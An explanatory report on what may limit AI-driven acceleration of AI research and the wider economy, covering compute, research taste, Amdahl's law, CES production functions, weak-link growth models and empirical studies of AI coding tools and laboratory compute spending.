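# Bottlenecks on AI-driven acceleration of AI research and the wider economy

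## How AI helps to build AI, and what could hold it back

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. It includes ideas, code, experiments, data and training. For most of the field's history people did all of this themselves, but that has changed quickly. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Nobody outside the company has published a check on these figures.

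If AI systems help build better AI systems, those may help even more, and progress may compound. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the complete version, now called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. No system does this yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI "may be capable of it in the near future". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, lists his statement with seven years of similar warnings.

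How fast this happens depends on bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a scarce input or slow step that holds back the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs become. Following one improvement through a laboratory can help show where the bottlenecks might lie.

### The research cycle

A researcher has an idea, writes the code for it and tries it on a small model. If the idea works, the lab uses it in a large training run. The lab then evaluates the new model, and its staff use that model in the next round of research.

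Most research ideas are modest, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the procedure that adjusts the model during training. AI systems can now propose such ideas and follow them up. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Agents did much worse in an experiment Salvaggio describes from the summer of 2026, which gave them only the research questions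 from unpublished papers. They managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had obviously failed. So the scarce input at this step is research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and judging what the results mean, and for now it comes mostly from people.

AI contributes most to AI development by writing code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, points out that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

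Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These numbers depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. They do show that a well-specified experiment no longer needs much human time, though it still needs chips to run on.

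The large training run uses far more chips and can occupy them for months. Here AI mostly helps with supporting work. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. AI also helps prepare training material. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. One participant, an employee of a leading AI company, had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. This step uses up computing power, calendar time and good data.

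Evaluation is also partly automated. Laboratories use language models on a large scale to grade other models' answers and filter training data, a technique called "LLM-as-a-judge". It works best when an answer is clearly right or wrong. People still have to judge which results to trust when the answer is less clear.

The company then starts using the new model in its own work, often before the public can use it. Toner and colleagues found that each generation takes over tasks that previously needed a person. A company can choose to delay this step. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though work on safety and security is exempt.

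### Three uses of computing power

Almost every step of that cycle uses computing power, or compute. Laboratories use experiment compute to test research ideas, training compute to train models that people will use or that the company will release, and inference compute to run trained models, including AI systems that work as researchers. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses.

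Training a model takes enormously more computation than running one copy of it, which is why research labour could become so abundant. (Research labour here means the thinking and coding that goes into AI research, whether people or AI systems do it.) Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a worked example in a 2023 post on Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff. Suppose a human-level AI takes 10³² operations to train, over four months. Four months is about 10⁷ seconds, so the chips deliver roughly 10²⁵ operations per second. Set a tenth of them to running AI researchers that need 10¹⁶ operations per second each, and the result is

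10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million AI researchers.

The example starts from about 20,000 good human researchers working on AI software, and by its calculation the AI workforce would double the efficiency of that software in about a month. But the calculation includes only labour. The workforce has grown 5,000-fold and the supply of chips has not, so each AI researcher would get one five-thousandth of the experiment compute that each human could have had on the same machines. Whether a month is realistic depends on how much this smaller share of compute matters, which is a recurring point of disagreement about bottlenecks in AI research.

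Doubling the efficiency of software is an example of algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same computation through better methods. Some companies track it with "compute multipliers". If a new method reaches the same training result with half the computation, its multiplier is 2. Multipliers can combine, so two independent methods with multipliers of 2 and 1.5 together let each chip do the work of three. An Anthropic text that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in November emphasizes this stacking and predicts that Claude will eventually discover multipliers entirely by itself. "Effective compute" is actual computation adjusted for algorithmic progress, so it can grow even when a company buys no new chips.

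### Faster research and a changed economy

How much AI can speed up AI research is a separate question from how soon a capable AI would change the rest of the economy, and the answers could be very different.

A task is automatable when AI could do it in principle, and automated when AI actually does it. In Alexander's plumbing example, a very clever AI might know everything about pipes but still be unable to fix one until somebody connected it to a robot body. Plumbing would then be automatable as far as intelligence goes, but human plumbers would still do all the work. Office work can also be automatable before it is automated, because a company may first have to adapt the model to its particular tasks.

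Participants at the CSET workshop disagreed about how wide the gap would be. Some found it self-evident that an AI good enough to run AI research would be good at most other things. Others thought it would need costly new data for every field it entered. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement to uncertainty about how little data a system needs to learn a new task (its sample efficiency) and how far a field depends on trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. If AI systems learn from few examples and can practise in simulation, large effects on the world could follow soon after the automation of AI research. If not, there will be a lag, possibly a long one. Anthropic, which has a commercial incentive to promise rapid change, also expects physical and social constraints to determine how quickly most people experience change, because more intelligence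 cannot, for example, reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades until decades have passed.

### What AI researchers name as limits

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from nonprofits. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. One frontier researcher saw no limit "other than maybe data", which they thought sets the ceiling on self-improvement. Some of those who raised compute saw it as an engineering problem that further scaling would solve, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

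Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said ideas are easy to generate, and the difficulty is in rejecting the bad ones. Another participant said human time is currently "a very key constraint on progress", but expected that to change once models can judge their own answers.

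The interviews were open-ended, and a person who never mentioned data may still think it matters, so the counts of 11 and five should not be read as votes. The sample was also not random (the interviewers invited 182 people), and one author devised the categories alone. The split by employer may be more informative. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers attributed their view to having seen earlier objections fail up close. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate when they have investors to please.

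Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives numbers from March 2024 interviews with only five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked how much faster AI progress would go in an extreme case where every employee gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply research labour by 900, while the supply of chips for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate.

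| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time it would take in the scenario | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
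| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

The speed-up factor is the pace of progress with AI help divided by the pace without it, which here is the second column divided by the third. Even in the most optimistic answer, 900 times the labour produces 20 times the pace. Most of the researchers said this was because experiments take time to run and chips are limited. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power.

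They disagreed about how much more research clever AI researchers could do with those chips. Researcher 1 guessed that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up the experimental work by 5%, while Researcher 3 guessed tenfold. The dispute is largely about whether small experiments predict the results of large ones, which they sometimes do not. One interviewee noted that training a model on human ratings of its answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested the method only on small models might have abandoned it.

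These estimates deserve only modest weight. Forethought found its interviewees through existing professional contacts and thinks they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. They answered about a year before Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appeared. The scenario makes progress easier by supplying the chips that run the AI workers for free, on top of the company's normal supply, whereas in a real company the AI workers would compete with experiments for chips. But it also leaves out a way to speed progress up, since several interviewees expected a company with that much labour to use some of it to earn money, buy more chips and design better ones.

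### Why the same evidence does not settle the matter

The CSET workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation proceeds.

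In the explosive scenario, AI does a growing share of AI R&D, and the boost to productivity climbs from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond, as faster research overcomes each obstacle. A "fizzle" starts the same way, but the research yields too little to keep improving the systems that do it, and capabilities level off early. AI may also take over coding and experiments but never learn to devise new research programmes or operate data centres, in which case the people doing those jobs would set the pace. Or the work may keep changing, so that whenever AI masters one part of it, further progress needs some new contribution from people.

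Optimists and sceptics can each explain evidence that seems to favour the other side. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while optimists blamed a fault in the software tools that would soon disappear. When AI automates more research tasks, optimists conclude that the feedback loop is speeding up. Sceptics reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, and that progress on them only brings research closer to the point where the harder tasks hold it back.

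Newer evidence has the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had inside a leading laboratory, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" to further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR was studying a company whose pace had roughly doubled, and a limit that would prevent a tenfold speed-up might not appear at twofold.

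Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas, and finally to setting research direction. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the last two abilities, and they warn that little evidence of progress on them may appear until shortly before full automation.

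## Why the slowest step limits the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, 90 to write the code and 10 for a person to check it. An AI system that writes code ten times faster cuts the 90 hours to 9, but the checking still takes 10. The project now takes 19 hours, so the team is about 5.3 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the 10 hours of checking would limit the speed-up to tenfold.

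### Amdahl's law

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

In the example, p is 0.9 and s is 10, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 10.

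The formula quantifies Kwa's warning about the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. If coding took half of an engineer's time and AI made it eight times faster, the engineer would get about 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time at all, the engineer would get only twice as much done.

Speeding up one step also changes which improvement is worth making next. In the example, checking began as a tenth of the work and is now more than half of it. Doubling the coding speed now would save 4.5 hours per project, while doubling the checking speed would save 5.

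Applying Amdahl's law to a team assumes that people move to the slow step. Suppose ten people do the project, nine coding and one checking, each for ten hours. If the coders get ten times faster but can't check code, the team finishes no more projects than before, because the checker was already fully busy. The team gets the 5.3-fold gain only if the coders spend most of their freed time checking.

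As a forecast, the law is weak because it treats p and the amount of checking as fixed. If AI makes code very easy to produce, a team might write many more automatic tests, so that a person needs only 5 hours to check a project, and the speed-up would be 7.1. But if the AI's code is long and hard to follow, and checking takes 20 hours, the speed-up falls to 3.4. The formula is right in both cases, but you have to know how the work will change before you can forecast with it.

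### When one input runs short

In Amdahl's law each project needs a set amount of each step. Research is often more flexible than that, since a laboratory short of chips can have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to AI research. Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute.

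Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of labour to compute by about σ per cent. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 (ρ below 0), meaning that each is of limited use without the other, and substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ above 0).

To see where the ceiling comes from, set K and L to 1, so that Y is also 1. Now hold compute fixed and add labour. If ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L gets bigger. With ρ = −0.4 it is about 0.40 for ten times the labour and 0.06 for a thousand times. In the limit the labour term disappears and leaves

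Y = α^(1/ρ).

For α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 this is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. An unlimited number of researchers would make progress 5.7 times as fast and no faster. (A shrinking term raises output here because the outer exponent, 1/ρ, is negative too.)

Amdahl's law is a special case of the CES formula. When ρ = −1 and K = 1, the CES formula becomes Amdahl's formula, with p = 1 − α and s = L.

As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1 − α). With equal exponents, multiplying labour by 10 multiplies output by √10, or about 3.2, and multiplying labour by 100 multiplies output by 10. Each doubling of output takes four times the labour, so returns diminish, but output has no upper limit.

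The table shows the effect when α = 0.5 and compute is fixed. The 900-fold column matches the scenario that Forethought's interviewers put to five AI researchers in 2024.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
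| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 30 | none |

With ten times the labour, the rows are fairly close together. With 900 times, they range from 2 to 30, roughly similar to the researchers' own answers, which ranged from 1.5 to 20. The ceilings differ greatly from row to row.

This makes ρ very hard to pin down from ordinary data. Forethought notes that most estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Doubling the labour gives 1.33 times the output if ρ is −1 and 1.41 times if ρ is 0, and a small measurement error could easily hide that difference. Yet which value is right determines whether an enormous AI workforce would double the pace of progress or multiply it many times over. Nobody has tested the CES formula at such high ratios of labour to capital, and economists use it partly because it is mathematically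 convenient.

The value of −0.4 is based on an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at about 0.7. The research institute Epoch AI used −0.4 to illustrate how a software-driven acceleration could die out. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely for AI research. The disagreement is mostly about how experiments use compute.

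Besides compute, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, data and the chips that run the AI workers as possible scarce inputs. It tracks the risk of a bottleneck with a different kind of elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by 1%. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents, the elasticity for labour stays at 0.5 however much labour there is. With ρ = −0.4, it also starts at 0.5 but falls to about 0.06 by the time labour has grown 900-fold. So a feedback loop that is strong today may weaken as it runs, even though AI keeps improving.

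### Weak links in the economy

Economists apply the same reasoning to the whole economy by dividing it into many tasks. In 2019 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to study AI. According to the summary of their work in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), tasks that resist automation may hold growth back, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

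Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks "weak links". In their model, people or machines can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which a computer does very quickly once a person has decided which matrix to invert.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all spending, while nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

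(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The CES ceiling applies here too, with 1 − s in place of α. Software's share s of the American economy is about 2%, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% if σ = 0.3.

The paper then considers a much larger case, in which half of all labour income pays for cognitive work that AI could do, making s about one third. With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity at all of this work raises output by only about 19%. That seems very small for such a large change, and it depends heavily on σ. With σ = 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ = 0.75 output more than triples.

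The best evidence for a low σ may be the share of income that goes to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because prices fell faster than use grew. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have grown. But those computers mostly got better at things computers already did. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, machines that take over new tasks push capital's share of income up, so this record is a weaker guide to an AI that keeps moving into new work.

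The tasks that never get automated matter most in the long run. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and people still did the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold, given an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring an old building. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes instead.

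How soon these effects would appear depends on how fast automation spreads. If it continues at the pace of American business since 1950, incomes in the model are only 13% above the old trend in 2060, and for the next 75 years it makes almost no difference whether some tasks can never be automated. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth in the model is close to 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer usable at that point.

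These dates deserve little confidence. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it relies on ChatGPT's estimate of how many tasks firms automated each year because its authors had no existing record. If the true rate was half that estimate, the productivity of machines in American business may have grown faster than that of people by as little as 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with at least 3.6 in the main estimate.

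*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. But one can accept weak links and still expect rapid growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

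### Writing code and shipping software

Software is a good test of the argument because AI has greatly sped up one step and the later steps leave public records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, since developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. They compared each pair about 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

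The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit and run code under supervision; and autonomous agents, which take a whole task and return finished changes. With the effects of all three added together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes), but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions meant for users).

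The pattern is clearest when each tool is looked at separately. In this table, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the fitted formula | Interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | starting value | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
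| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The third column comes from a chain of CES functions. At each stage, the developer combines the previous stage's output with more human effort. Demirer and colleagues fitted the functions to the autocomplete results and got σ of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75 on the previous stage's output. With those values, even unlimited code could raise the number of files by only about 59%. After four more stages, releases would rise by about 9.5%. Autocomplete, at about 9%, had therefore already delivered nearly all the increase in releases that faster code-writing alone could produce.

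Interactive agents then raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling. This is consistent with the weak-link argument, because the agents helped with later steps as well as with writing code, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Autonomous agents go further and open pull requests themselves, and pull requests rose by 72% while commits rose by only 34%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later steps as the tools improve, and that the gap between code written and software shipped may narrow.

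The evidence that agents have overcome the bottleneck is weaker than it looks from the averages. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code, but by about 1% for GitHub's own interactive agent and hardly at all for OpenAI's Codex. These estimates are imprecise because most developers publish too few releases to be counted. The people who chose each tool may also differ. The σ of 0.25 is based on one early tool and five measured stages, so it is better treated as evidence of strong complementarity than as a constant of software production.

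Developers may also adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look better than it is. The study checks for this by running the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but adopting the packaging tool Docker was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%. That is much less than the 109% for interactive agents, but it suggests that some of the measured gain may not come from AI. *Who is using AI to code?*, by Daniotti and colleagues, looks at programmers in general and estimates that AI writes 29% of the Python functions in the United States and has raised code contributions by 3.6%, a far smaller gain.

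Software also needs to find users after it is published. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users' attention is limited.

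An AI laboratory doesn't need to find customers for its training code, so that last obstacle mostly doesn't apply to AI research. The earlier obstacles still apply, because somebody has to review the code and decide what is ready to use.

### Reorganising around the scarce step

People usually find ways around a bottleneck once it starts to hold them back. Forethought points out that estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to 0, and Cobb-Douglas describes long-run economic growth quite well. It borrows an explanation Charles Jones suggested in 2003. A factory that suddenly gets many more workers can't do much with them until it has more machines. But given time, firms invent methods that make good use of whatever they have plenty of.

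A large AI workforce might do the same for research, and Forethought suggests this could take days or weeks where human organisations take years. AI researchers could also become smarter as well as more numerous, which the usual estimates of ρ don't cover. A laboratory also doesn't need every approach to work. If one route to better AI needs large experiments and another needs mostly thought, it can pursue the second.

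In principle, AI labour could even replace the chips used for experiments completely. With unlimited AI workers, a laboratory could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though this would be hopelessly inefficient because the workers themselves run on chips. A strict ceiling therefore can't hold for literally unlimited labour, but we can infer little from this about the amounts of labour anyone will actually have.

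The claim about days or weeks is a guess. Reorganising research is a kind of research, because a laboratory has to try a new method before it can rely on it, and the trial may need the same scarce chips or reviewers. An AI workforce could redesign an experiment's paperwork overnight and still have to wait for the result.

Jones's later work conflicts with this reply less than it appears to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ describes substitution when the set of automated tasks is fixed. Once firms can automate more tasks, capital replaces labour more easily than σ alone would suggest. Their reading of history supports this. They estimate that the American economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones.

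So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI can take over the steps that now limit progress, and whether it can take over all of them. Amdahl's law shows why the last few steps matter so much. In the 100-hour project, an AI that could do nine of the ten hours of checking would raise the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100, and one that could also do the last hour would remove the limit.

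## Computing power for experiments and the time training takes

Much of AI research is trial and error. No theory reliably predicts how much a change to the training method will improve a model, so researchers train one model with the change and one without it, then compare them. Training both takes chips and time, however quickly a person or an AI system came up with the idea and wrote the code.

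Researchers also have to test changes in combination, because the efficiency gains from separate changes don't always multiply in full. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, altering one component at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same score. Multiplied together, the separate gains implied that the newest design would be 21.7 times as efficient as the oldest, but with all the changes combined it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

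### When small tests mislead

Laboratories save compute by testing ideas on small models first. This works well if a change gives the same benefit at every size, and many changes do. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a version without several improvements made after 2017. As the models grew, the gap between them stayed about the same.

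The Transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), grew with the amount of computation used. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation typical of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. A researcher who compared the two designs only at the smallest size would have picked the right one but underestimated its advantage about tenfold. Researchers who run only small tests could also wrongly reject an idea that helps only in large models.

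Researchers try to get around this problem by training a series of models of increasing size and fitting a scaling law, a formula for how the error falls as computation grows. But scaling laws can also be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used them to recommend that developers with more compute should spend most of it on bigger models and relatively little on more training data. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, an incomplete count of their parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Following the mistaken advice did very little harm at the sizes Kaplan had tested, but the harm grew as models got larger.

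A series of small experiments can still show that an idea improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But such experiments can't show how far the trend continues, and their figures for larger models also rely on extrapolation.

### How laboratories divide their chips

Companies spend most of their development compute on finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. A final training run is the one that produces the released version of a model.

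| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest pays for experiments at various scales, artificial training data and models that the companies never release.

The last column is uncertain because companies rarely publish what a final run cost. Denain and Wu estimated the number of operations each model took to train, worked out how many chip-hours that would need, and assumed a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Hailuo 02, a MiniMax video model, accounts for about 40% of the company's training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares.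 The table also measures spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the cost, because chips sit idle more often during experiments while jobs fail or researchers fix errors.

AI companies also use many of the same chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

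The newest figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. It spent $2.38 billion of this on serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, on training, research and internal use. That minimum share was just over half in the first half of 2025. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource that all its workloads share, and customers want more of it than the company has.

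In that filing, "training, research and internal use" includes both experiments and the copies of Claude that help Anthropic's staff design them. A chip can do only one of these at a time. Suppose a laboratory uses 10% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 90% for experiments, and that the pace of research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal exponents. If the laboratory moves to an even split, it gets five times as many AI researchers but loses 44% of its experiment compute, and research goes about 1.7 times as fast. The even split gives the fastest research, so moving more chips to AI researchers would slow it down.

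### What the laboratories' own choices suggest

How much a laboratory loses by running fewer experiments depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Most arguments about σ in AI use an estimate from manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it using data from AI companies.

Their method relies on prices. If computation gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that keeps its costs down will use more compute per employee, and the size of that shift reveals σ. They fitted

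ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computation.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, giving 27 observations, each of one company in one year. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Reliable wage data come from the accounts of DeepMind (up to 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018). Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of computation by dividing the rental price of the chips each company was probably using by the number of operations those chips can perform.

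Research compute was the hardest to measure. It was assumed to always be a third of the training compute of each company's known models, as estimated by Epoch AI, because a press report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

This first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute would be strong substitutes. A very large AI workforce could then keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips.

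The second version allows for the growth of models. An experiment that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about GPT-4, so what matters may be how many experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute),

where x allows for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and frontier experiments perfect complements. Extra researchers would then be useless without extra experiments.

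The same spending supports different conclusions in the two versions. Over the period, computation got much cheaper relative to wages, yet compute took up a growing share of the companies' budgets. If people spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, they are using it in place of other things, so in one version compute looks like a substitute for labour. The other version accounts for the largest models growing faster than the price of computation fell. If computation becomes ten times cheaper and a frontier training run becomes a hundred times larger, each frontier experiment costs ten times as much. The companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on compute as these experiments got more expensive, so they probably can't do without it.

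Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row addresses the possibility that something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, raised both their pay and their use of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but a σ of 0.89 would mean that labour and compute are mild complements even in the first version. The margins of error on that estimate and the one for 2020 onwards both include 1, so the case for strong substitution is weaker than the main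 estimate suggests.

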